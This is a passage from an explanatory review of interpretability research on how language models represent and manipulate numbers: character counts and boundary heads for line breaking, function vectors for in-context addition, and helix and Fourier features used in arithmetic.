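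The attention patterns differ, but this is weak evidence against successor heads as Gould and colleagues define them. A successor head that attends to "Thursday" when the last item is "Friday" would incorrectly output "Friday". Pythia's top candidate is therefore probably a previous-token head selected by accident. All five of OLMo's candidates are in the first layer, where attention comes before the MLP, so they take raw embeddings as input and cannot use the path from the embedding through the first MLP to the OV matrix.

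*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how language models count, uses the term "successor-like" for a local pattern of attention and does not assume that the heads increment anything. Successor scores for the heads of OLMo and OLMoE, which can be calculated from the weights alone, would show whether these models have successor heads in the original sense.

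## Comparing a running count with a limit

Besides its OV matrix, an attention head has a second fixed map that determines how strongly it attends to each token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, some heads use this map to compare two numbers by rotation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found these heads by studying how the model breaks lines (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025).

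Emails, source code and old documents often have a maximum line width, so a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 with its space, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

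Haiku receives only tokens, and nothing in the text states the line-width limit. To predict a newline, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

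### The count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, giving one vector for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variation. In the first three, the vectors form a curve much like the helix for written numbers, and in the other three they twist in a more complicated way. A linear probe still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which is another example of a linear fit working well on a curved representation.

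A sparse dictionary of features describes the same curve in pieces. Ten features cover the range of counts, and usually two are active at once. At the word "called" in the example, the two active features cover counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features represent the count less precisely on long lines.

With 150 dimensions, the model could give every count a vector similar only to those of nearby counts. Fitting these vectors into six dimensions makes the curve they trace ripple. As the gap between two counts grows, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound *ringing*.

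Several heads in the model's first layer estimate the count in parallel, each from the last newline and a window of recent tokens, rather than adding each token's length to a stored total. One of them attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, while increasing activation along the directions for counts of 5 to 20. Once the newline is out of its window, the head defaults to a count of about 40, then adjusts this up if the recent tokens are long and down if they are short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions and the sum of the outputs is curved. Five such heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 0.97.

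### Turning one curve against the other

The newline tokens also carry a count of the characters since the previous newline, which is the width of the finished line. This width has its own curve. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

A head compares the two curves through its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is

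$$s_{ij}=(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j),$$

and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Here $x_i$ contains the current count and $x_j$, at the newline, contains the line width. The score is high when the two matrices turn these vectors to point the same way.

A small example shows how this can detect an approaching limit. Put both the count $c$ and the width $w$ on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and let $W_Q$ rotate the count by 10 degrees while $W_K$ leaves the width alone. A count of 45 sits at 90 degrees, the point $(0, 1)$, and the rotation moves it to $(-0.17, 0.98)$. That is exactly where a width of 50 sits, at 100 degrees, so the dot product is 1. A count of 20 moves to $(0.64, 0.77)$, and its dot product with the same width is 0.64. In general the dot product is

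$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(w-c-5)\big),$$

which peaks when five characters remain. This holds for every width, so the same rotation that matches 45 with 50 also matches 75 with 80.

As in the Clock algorithm, one slow circle gives a very broad peak, and a faster circle sharpens it. Here the second circle has 12 degrees per character, so the head must rotate it by 60 degrees for the same offset:

| Characters remaining | Slow circle | Fast circle | Sum |
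|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.87 | −1.00 | −0.13 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The fast circle also causes a false match at 35, which is another instance of the ringing. The softmax suppresses this false match. If the head multiplies these sums by 10, the odds of attending to the newline are about 150 times lower at 35 than at 5.

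Haiku's heads behave similarly. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the equal width, but the similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After the directions were transformed by the query and key matrices of one head, which they call a *boundary head*, the similarity reached almost 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The boundary head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

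If the model represented the count and the width each as a single coordinate on a straight line, the attention head could only scale and shift them before multiplying. For a given width, the score would then rise or fall steadily with the count, so it could not peak just before the limit.

### Several heads with different offsets

A single boundary head cannot measure how much space is left, because its attention falls off on both sides of the peak. In the example, 0 and 10 characters remaining give the same score. Gurnee and colleagues found that one real head could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17.

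Haiku solves this with about three boundary heads in the same layer, each with its own offset. One head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another's between 5 and 15, and the third's between 10 and 20. As a head's attention to the newline rises and falls, its output moves back and forth along nearly the same line. The three outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve with the amounts of remaining space spread evenly along it.

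### Does the next word fit?

The model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each amount of remaining space and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15 characters. The averages for each quantity lie on a gently curved line, and the two lines are in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

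This layout makes the comparison easy. Suppose the horizontal coordinate is the number of characters left and the vertical coordinate is the length of the next word, including its space. With 8 characters left, "tin" is at $(8, 4)$ and "aluminum" is at $(8, 9)$. The diagonal separates the words that fit, which lie on or below it, from those that don't. In Haiku, a plane fitted to the averages separates real cases with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a random token before a newline against a random token before something else 91% of the time.

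A fixed threshold on a difference is enough here, so no rotation is necessary. With only 15 values to distinguish, a slightly curved line seems to be precise enough. Words of several tokens need some mechanism in addition to the plane.

### Changing the count by hand

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace representing the count from an early layer, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and barely changed elsewhere. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace representing the remaining space had the same effect.

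They also edited the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average vector for another count, with a matching change at the previous token. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Editing the remaining dimensions instead also changed the newline prediction.

A third experiment interfered with the heads' attention. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line length drew these heads' attention away and disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly looked like code or delimiters.

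A model also seems to start relying on the curve as it learns to break lines. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width. Deleting the count's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. The curve appeared at about the same time as accurate line breaks.

### Which tests the rotation passes

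The operator in a boundary head maps a character count to the line width a few characters larger. The head only compares the result with the width at the newline for a match. Unlike a successor head, it doesn't write the result into the residual stream.

The rotation does well on the coverage test, since one pair of matrices aligns the two curves over the whole range of widths that Gurnee and colleagues plotted (40 to 150). Overfitting is not much of a concern, because the matrices are the model's own weights and the probes were trained without reference to them. But the model had probably seen all these widths in training.

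Whether the shift can be composed with itself is untested. The shifted count exists only inside the head, so the model has no way to apply the shift twice. The geometry would allow it, at least approximately. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a linear map can slide a curve made of circles along itself by rotating each circle, which is impossible for most strongly curved lines. Haiku's count curve is close to this form, since waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

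The evidence on regularity is encouraging but incomplete. Of the three heads compared, one kept the curves aligned, one turned them clockwise and one turned them anticlockwise. We would expect this from a family of rotations with offsets of zero, a small positive number and a small negative number. Nobody seems to have measured whether the angles grow in proportion to the offsets.

The comparison mostly passes the use test. The experiments changed its inputs, where the heads attend, and its output, and each change affected the line breaks, but none of them changed the rotation itself. A direct test would rotate the queries of all the boundary heads by the angle that corresponds to five more characters and check whether the model breaks its lines five characters earlier.

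### The count in Llama

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the same count in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe worked best at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. Three principal components explained 96.8% of the variance of the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Two of the components trace a circle and the third rises almost steadily, so the vectors form a helix with a single turn of about 155 characters.

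That period probably depends more on the data than on Llama. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used text wrapped at 150 characters and found fitted periods between 154 and 156 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three separately trained models are unlikely to share such a period by chance. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn in these dimensions, and the share of variance explained by an ideal helix fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

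Llama uses the subspace. With lines of 150 characters, its line breaks normally missed the limit by an average of 7.6 characters, after allowing for the length of the next word. Deleting the three components raised the average error to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect. But deleting the three directions that probes had found for an ideal helix had little effect at widths up to 150 characters. The model apparently uses the count but doesn't depend on those exact directions.

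Todd and colleagues then trained a few added weights to pull the count vectors towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's output. Over widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Training a probe's output to equal the count reduced the error almost as much as the helix training, to 7.9, so the shape itself contributed little. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error slightly, to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere.

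These experiments replicate the curve but not the rotation. The evidence for the rotation in a second model comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given number of words and found three heads in layer 18 whose outputs track the distance to the end. The same heads also do this when the model has to infer the length. Given two random strings of equal length, the model ends a third string at about that length. Replacing the vectors at the closing delimiters with those from a prompt with shorter strings makes the model stop correspondingly early.

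These heads represent the current position in their queries and the target length in their keys, each as a point on a curve. Two heads match best where position equals length, and the third matches best with longer targets. All three share one key matrix, so their differences must come from their query matrices. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads' output signal near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, so the operator applies well beyond line breaks.

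### Comparisons without a rotation

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a different mechanism in a model that judges which of two numbers is larger. An attention head only copies the first number to the position of the second, where each number has its own straight direction. MLP neurons then compare the two within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results.

Models can differ in where they process the same comparison. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, tested six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and each model was at least 98% accurate. In the four Qwen models, one or two heads in a single layer produce the signal for "greater than", which is not visible in the input to that layer. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the relevant information appears earlier and is spread over more components.

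Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for curves and rotations in four other tasks, including indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found clean curves only where the model can compute the quantity from the current token. For indentation, heads in Qwen3-4B rotated the curves much more strongly than heads in two Gemma models and kept the values in order. For the size of numbers, the Qwen3-4B heads that rotated the curves did not keep the values in order, so they could not serve as a "+5" the way a boundary head does.

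## Inferring how much to add from examples

A successor head always adds one, and a boundary head's offset is fixed in its weights. In other tasks, the amount to add depends on the prompt. Given "2→5, 11→14, 40→", a good model continues with 43, although the number 3 never appears in the prompt. The model has to infer the amount from the examples, bring it to the last token and add it to 40.

### Function vectors

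In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry information about a task from the examples to the last token. They gave GPT-J lists of examples, such as words with their opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token over many lists for the same task. The sum of these averages over ten heads is the task's *function vector*. Adding it to the residual stream of prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

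The function vector for opposites cannot be a translation that turns each word into its opposite. As with "six months after", applying the relation twice returns the original word, and no translation except zero can do that. Later layers must therefore do something that depends on the word. Todd and colleagues describe the function vector as triggering a computation rather than performing it. Consistent with this, the vector lost most of its effect when they added it in late layers, where little computation remains.

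A function vector for "add 3" could work the same way. It would then be closer to an operand than to an operator, since it would supply the amount to add and later layers would do the addition.

### Three heads for "add k"

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied prompts with five examples of the form "x→y", where $y=x+k$. The inputs ran from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, got 87% right. An advantage of this design is that the last input, such as 40, doesn't hint at how much to add, whereas a country's name might suggest that the task is to name its capital.

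To find the heads that matter, Hu and colleagues learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the model's 1,024 heads. They trained the weights so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs would make the model add $k$ when given a prompt containing only "x→". A penalty pushed most weights to zero, leaving 33 heads. The unweighted sum of these heads' outputs produced the right answer 85% of the time, versus 31% for 33 heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' method.

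Most of the 33 heads do not need to carry $k$. Hu and colleagues replaced a head's average output for one $k$ with its average over all values of $k$, which keeps only what the tasks have in common, such as answering with a number. The vector still worked 79% of the time after they did this to all but three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13.

Removing the information about $k$ from these three heads in ordinary five-example prompts cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. Removing it from three others of the 33 heads rarely made much difference. But 43% is still far better than guessing among thirty amounts, so some information about $k$ must reach the answer by other routes.

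### The coordinates of the amount

Each of the three heads has thirty average vectors, one for each $k$. Six principal components capture 97% of the variation among them, and keeping only these six dimensions lowered the function vector's accuracy from 79% to 76%. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that such a low-dimensional subspace should appear more generally when tasks differ only in a few underlying quantities, though they don't claim that it explains the whole circuit.

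Within the six dimensions, Hu and colleagues found six directions along which the vectors vary as waves in $k$, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The vectors for "add 7" and "add 17" therefore have nearly the same coordinates in the first four directions and differ mainly in the last two.

This suggests that the first four directions hold the units digit of $k$ and the last two its rough size. Hu and colleagues tested this by keeping or deleting each group. When they kept only the first four in the strongest head, the units digit of the answer was usually right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they deleted those four, wrong units digits accounted for almost all the errors. Similar tests supported the role of the last two directions. Deleting the period-2 direction alone did little. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a guess between odd and even is right half the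 time, but the period-10 directions may also supply the missing information, since a number's last digit determines whether it is odd.

In the Llama models, the vector for "add $k$" largely varies regularly with $k$. Six simple functions describe thirty vectors, which would be very unlikely if the model stored an unrelated vector for each amount. However, values up to 30 cover only three fifths of a wave of period 50, so that direction could just as well be a curved measure of size that never repeats. Hu and colleagues also held out five values of $k$ when they chose the heads, but the vectors for those values still came from prompts that used them. A stricter test would fit the waves to 25 amounts, calculate the vector for a new amount, and check whether the model adds that amount.

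The result also depends on the model. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 91% of problems correctly when given five examples, but a function vector built from its best three heads reached only 29%. One of these heads showed the same waves. The other two behaved differently across the ranges 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30, perhaps because Qwen reads numbers digit by digit.

On the circles, the sum of the vectors for "add 3" and "add 4" points halfway between them, as in the Pizza algorithm. That is the direction for "add 3.5", not "add 7".

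### Is "add 3" related to 3?

Hu and colleagues' results partly answer Sutskever and Hinton's objection that the operator for "+3" should be related to the vector for 3. The vector for "add 3" uses periods 2, 5 and 10, which are also prominent in how Llama models represent the number 3. The simplest explanation is that the heads carry the amount as an ordinary number, while the output common to all values of $k$ indicates what to do with it.

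But two codes can share periods and still use unrelated directions. To find out whether the directions are related, someone would need to fit one linear map from the vector of each number $k$ to the vector of "add $k$" on some numbers and test it on others, which nobody seems to have done. Such a map would play the same role as the matrix for "plus" in Sutskever and Hinton's system.

### How the examples supply the amount

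Hu and colleagues traced where the amount to add came from by splitting each head's output into contributions from earlier tokens. Most of it came from the answers in the examples. In prompts whose examples disagreed about $k$, each answer's contribution was most similar to the vector for that example's $y-x$. For instance, the 5 in "2→5" contributes a vector most similar to the one for 3.

The head applies a fixed linear map to the activation at the 5's position, so earlier layers must already have computed the difference between 5 and 2 and stored it there. Hu and colleagues do not explain how those layers subtract.

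They did find that when one example gave an unusually weak signal for the right $k$, the others tended to give stronger ones. For the strongest head, the ten correlations between pairs of examples added up to about −1.7 on average. The lowest possible total for five signals is −2.5, at which the variations would cancel exactly if all five varied equally. With a total of −1.7 and equal weights, the variance of the summed signals is about 30% of what it would be if the signals were independent.

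Hu and colleagues call this self-correction. The correlations fit that description, but they don't show that errors in earlier examples change the signals from later ones. Adding an error at one example and measuring the signals from the next ones would test this more directly.

### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task in which the model must calculate a sum and then add an amount inferred from the examples. After "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the expected answer is 7. All six open models they tested picked up the pattern to some extent, and more often when given more examples. None of the examples had the same answer as the test question, so the models couldn't succeed by copying.

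Ye and colleagues looked for the source of the extra one in Google's open model Gemma-2 9B, using single-digit numbers. They used path patching, which is activation patching restricted to particular connections. They ran the model on an off-by-one prompt and on the same prompt with correct sums. Then they replaced a head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or another head. If this moved the answer from 7 towards 6, the connection carried part of the "+1".

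Working backwards from the logits, they found three groups of heads:

- Four *consolidation heads* in the last two layers attend mainly to the current token. Their combined effect favours the ordinary sum, and Ye and colleagues are unsure why.
- Six *function induction heads* act at the final "=" and attend to the answers in the examples.
- Eight *previous-token heads* act at those answers and attend to the "=" just before each one. At the "=" in "1+1=3", the model has prepared to predict 2, so a head that looks back from the 3 can pick up information about the mismatch.

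The name "function induction" comes from induction heads, which copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Ye and colleagues propose that the circuit does something similar with a function. The previous-token heads record how each answer differs from the expected one, and the function induction heads apply that difference to the new question.

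With sixteen examples, Gemma was right 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from the run with correct sums, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

Heads that just wrote "7" would give the same result, so that experiment alone doesn't show that the heads carry "+1". Ye and colleagues therefore added the heads' outputs from off-by-one prompts to a copying prompt, "2=2, 3=", where the model should answer 3. They varied the last number $x$ and included three weaker heads. The nine heads together raised the logit of $x+1$ across the range of inputs.

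Each head supplied only part of the function. One promoted $x+1$, another promoted all digits above $x$, a third suppressed $x$, and a fourth suppressed $x-1$. Together they look more like several rough adjustments that add up to the right answer than like one rotation.

### The same heads in other tasks

The function induction heads also help with other shifts. Ye and colleagues tried offsets of −2, −1 and 2, and some heads changed their output to match. One specialized in shifts of two in either direction. Others suppressed the ordinary sum whatever the offset, so their output indicates only that the usual answer is wrong. Four small offsets, counting the original one, are too few to show whether the outputs vary regularly with the amount. Hu and colleagues' task provides much better evidence of regularity.

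The heads also shift letters. In one task, each example paired a multiple-choice question with the letter after the correct one. In another, each example paired a letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. Removing the six heads left Gemma with 12% accuracy on the first task and 36% on the second, and removing all nine brought both close to zero. The heads therefore carry something more general than a change to a number.

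Base-8 addition shows a limit of this mechanism. In base 8, 25+16 is 43, two more than the base-10 answer of 41. But 60+16 is 76 in both bases, because the units add up to less than 8. A model that starts from the base-10 sum must therefore adjust it for some problems but not others.

Gemma mostly failed to do so. It correctly left the sum alone in 93 of 100 problems that needed no change. Where only the units digit had to change, as in 25+16, it made that change in 14 of 100. Where both digits had to change, it changed both in 16 of 100. With the six heads removed, it never adjusted anything. The heads seem able to supply a shift, but the model rarely applies it under the right condition.

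### What performs the addition

These experiments explain how the amount to add reaches the last token much better than how the model adds it. Llama-3.2-3B got 64% right with five examples. Accuracy rose to 95% when Hu and colleagues instead used a bare prompt and added to it five times the average output of one head, along with the general output of the other heads. The model can evidently add $k$ more reliably than it can infer $k$ from five examples. The average, taken over a hundred prompts, is presumably also a cleaner signal than a single prompt provides.

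*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) suggests that models may carry out some tasks in a simple way. Later layers act on a task vector largely linearly, rotating vectors from early layers towards directions relevant to the task and mostly scaling vectors from later layers. This could be enough for classifying reviews as positive or negative, where every input has the same two possible answers. But "add 3" has to make 43 more likely after 40 and 13 more likely after 10, so the vector's effect must depend on the input.

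When a question states the amount, as in "six months after August", Feucht and colleagues found that the amount reaches the last token at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the MLP in layer 18 combines it with the month. Hu and colleagues' heads are in layers 13 and 15 of a closely related model with the same number of layers, so the MLP in layer 18 could also add an amount inferred from examples.

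In Llama-3-8B, Ye and colleagues found the function induction heads in layers 23 and 26, too late for an MLP in layer 18 to use their output. This order makes sense, since the model must calculate a sum before shifting it, but something other than that MLP must then perform the shift. Ye and colleagues suspect that later MLPs and attention heads do this, but they leave the question open.

If the layer-18 MLP adds inferred amounts, removing its addition neurons should damage "40→43" as much as "40+3". Removing them only after the model has calculated the ordinary sum should leave the off-by-one shift intact.

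## Adding two numbers in a pretrained model

A prompt such as "36+59=" states both numbers, so the model only has to add them and produce 95. Researchers have studied this task more closely than any other arithmetic task in pretrained models, but their accounts of how models do it sound quite different. Some researchers describe waves or clocks, while others describe rules of thumb or a lookup table.

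### Size and remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with OpenAI's 48-layer GPT-2-XL. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They then applied the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top prediction was rarely exact but often within 10 of the answer.

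They also turned the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for the possible answers, and split these logits into waves. For 15+93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers, and many other layers raise those of numbers around 108. Slow waves, with long periods, give the rough size of the answer, while fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, give its remainders. A slow wave doesn't need to peak exactly at 108, because the fast waves separate 108 from its neighbours.

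To test whether the slow and fast waves have these separate roles, Zhou and colleagues removed one or the other from the layers' contributions to the logits. They counted waves with a period above about 10.4 as slow and the rest as fast. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

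The errors also fit this account. Without the MLPs' slow waves, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without the attention layers' fast waves, its answers were off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention layers mainly do modular addition. The table supports the claim about size well, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about attention, because the filter shows which layers write the remainder towards the logits, not which layers compute it. A late attention head could read a remainder that has already been computed from the last token and pass it on. GPT-J has heads that do something very similar, as described below.

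The fast waves seem to come from pretraining. GPT-2-XL didn't develop them when trained on addition alone from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% when trained this way, but 100% in each of five runs when it started with frozen pretrained embeddings. The embeddings contain more than waves, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the circles, but it shows that a good layout of the inputs makes exact addition much easier to learn.

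### Layer by layer through GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the same three models, without further training, on the same 10,000 problems they used for the helix. They examined GPT-J most closely because its MLP neurons are not gated. Their account has four steps.

1. The tokens for $a$ and $b$ each hold a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
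3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of $a+b$ there.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn this helix into logits.

For the third step, they patched the residual stream at the last token with a fitted helix of $a+b$. At some layers, this nine-function helix restored more of the answer than the 27 strongest principal components did. The vectors at the last token therefore contain a compact code for the sum that later layers use.

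Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads gives 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the 20 by how much of each head's effect reaches the logits directly rather than through later components, and by which helices can replace the head's output.

| Number of heads | Layers | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9–14, plus one each in 16 and 18 | $a$ and $b$ | helices of $a$ and $b$, mostly for MLPs |
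| 4 | 15–18 | $a$, $b$ and the last token | helices of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ |
| 5 | 24–26, with one in 19 | the last token | helix of $a+b$, for the logits |

They checked this grouping of the heads by replacing each head's output with the helices of its group, and by letting the last five heads affect only the logits. Under these restrictions, the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their combined effect. Only the four mixed heads could be helping to create the sum, so the MLPs must do most of the computation. The last five heads take their input from earlier MLPs, so they pass on a sum already computed. If GPT-2-XL has heads like these last five, they would explain why Zhou and colleagues found fast waves in the attention outputs.

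Eleven MLPs account for 95% of the effect of all 28. The helix of $a+b$ fits the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly well, and these MLPs act mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the helix fits less well and more of the MLPs' effect goes directly to the logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at single neurons. They estimated each neuron's importance from gradients, which is much cheaper than patching every neuron, and kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons. With all the others fixed at their averages, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. They modelled the input of each remaining neuron as

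$$\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big[c_t\,t+\sum_{T}c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{T,t})}{T}\Big],$$

where $T$ runs over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers $c$ set the strength of each term, and the numbers $d$ set where each wave peaks. That makes 27 fitted numbers for a neuron's 10,000 inputs. When the fitted inputs replaced the real ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the same neurons and their real inputs.

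This test is demanding because the errors of thousands of fits could easily have accumulated and made the result meaningless. It shows that the important neurons mostly read from the helices. The fits also change at layer 19, as the account predicts. The terms in $a$ and $b$ dominate in MLPs 14 to 18, and the terms in $a+b$ dominate in later MLPs.

### Why the answers are off by ten

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was forgetting to carry, as a person who made such mistakes probably would be, and found that answers that were 10 too low did not come more often from problems that need a carry. The errors seem to come from reading out the sum rather than computing it.

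The helix makes these errors easy to explain. Suppose the model scores each possible answer by adding four cosines, one for each period, with equal weights. For 36+59, the right answer scores 4. The next table gives the scores of some wrong answers.

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
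| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

An answer that is off by 10 matches the correct answer on every circle except the largest, where the two are only 36 degrees apart, so it is by far the strongest competitor. GPT-J's actual logits also tend to fall slightly as the answers get larger, which explains why 85 would be a more common mistake than 105 when the correct sum is 95.

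Other models make similar errors. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four examples before each question and found that 93% of its errors were multiples of 10. The figure was 73% for Microsoft's small model Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the activations of the last three models, and the error pattern alone is weak evidence of circles, because any method that gets the last digit right and the size slightly wrong would produce it.

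### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm, but they don't know how its MLPs make the helix of $a+b$ from the helices of $a$ and $b$. They suspect that the MLPs use the formula for the cosine of a sum, but they could not isolate that computation.

This is a serious gap in the evidence that addition is a rotation. If it is, adding 59 should turn every number on the period-10 circle by 324 degrees, and the angle should come from the vector for 59. The experiments show a circle for $a$ and a circle for $b$ before the crucial layers, and a circle for $a+b$ after them. A table of digit pairs would produce the same $a+b$ circle if each entry wrote the point for the last digit of the sum, such as 5 for 6 and 9. The Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint of the two vectors and doubles its angle, would also produce it, so good fits before and after these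 layers don't distinguish rotation from either alternative.

There are plausible ways to fill the gap. In MLPs 14 to 18 the neurons read waves in $a$ plus waves in $b$, much like the neurons that McCracken and colleagues found in small networks. A large group of such neurons can produce the Clock's output if their peaks are spread evenly, although no single neuron multiplies anything. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) contains a more explicit recipe for plain ReLU neurons. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the angles of the two numbers on a circle. Then

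$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\tfrac12\big[(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)^2-(\sin\alpha+\sin\beta)^2-(\cos2\alpha+\cos2\beta)\big].$$

Each of the two brackets that need squaring is the sum of a term from $a$ and a term from $b$, which attention can supply. Eight ReLU neurons can approximate a square to within 1/49 over the range needed. The last bracket requires a circle with half the period, and GPT-J's helix includes circles with periods 10 and 5. The construction shows that an ordinary MLP could do this computation, but it is not evidence that GPT-J does it this way.

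Measuring the radius of the circle for $a+b$ could help distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The radius is the same for every pair of numbers in a Clock, but depends on the difference between them in a Pizza. On a Pizza's period-10 circle, it would shrink to zero for pairs like 36+51, whose last digits differ by 5, unless other neurons compensated. Another test would be to halve the radius of the circle for $a$ before it enters the MLPs. If the model multiplies exactly, as in a Clock, the output's radius would halve and its angle would stay the same, whereas if it takes a midpoint, as in a Pizza, the angle would shift towards that of $b$.

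The evidence is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix of $a+b$ recovers less of the effect at the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that Llama uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because of its gated neurons. However, a gated neuron can multiply two readings directly, so it suits the Clock better than a plain neuron does.

### A bag of heuristics

By contrast, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with many neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the problem and makes the answers that fit it slightly more likely. On their account, models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorize answers.

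A made-up example shows how a model could compute 36+59 with three neurons. One neuron raises the scores of the numbers from 90 to 99, another raises the scores of multiples of 5, and the third raises the scores of odd numbers. Each neuron favours many wrong answers, but 95 is the only number whose score all three raise.

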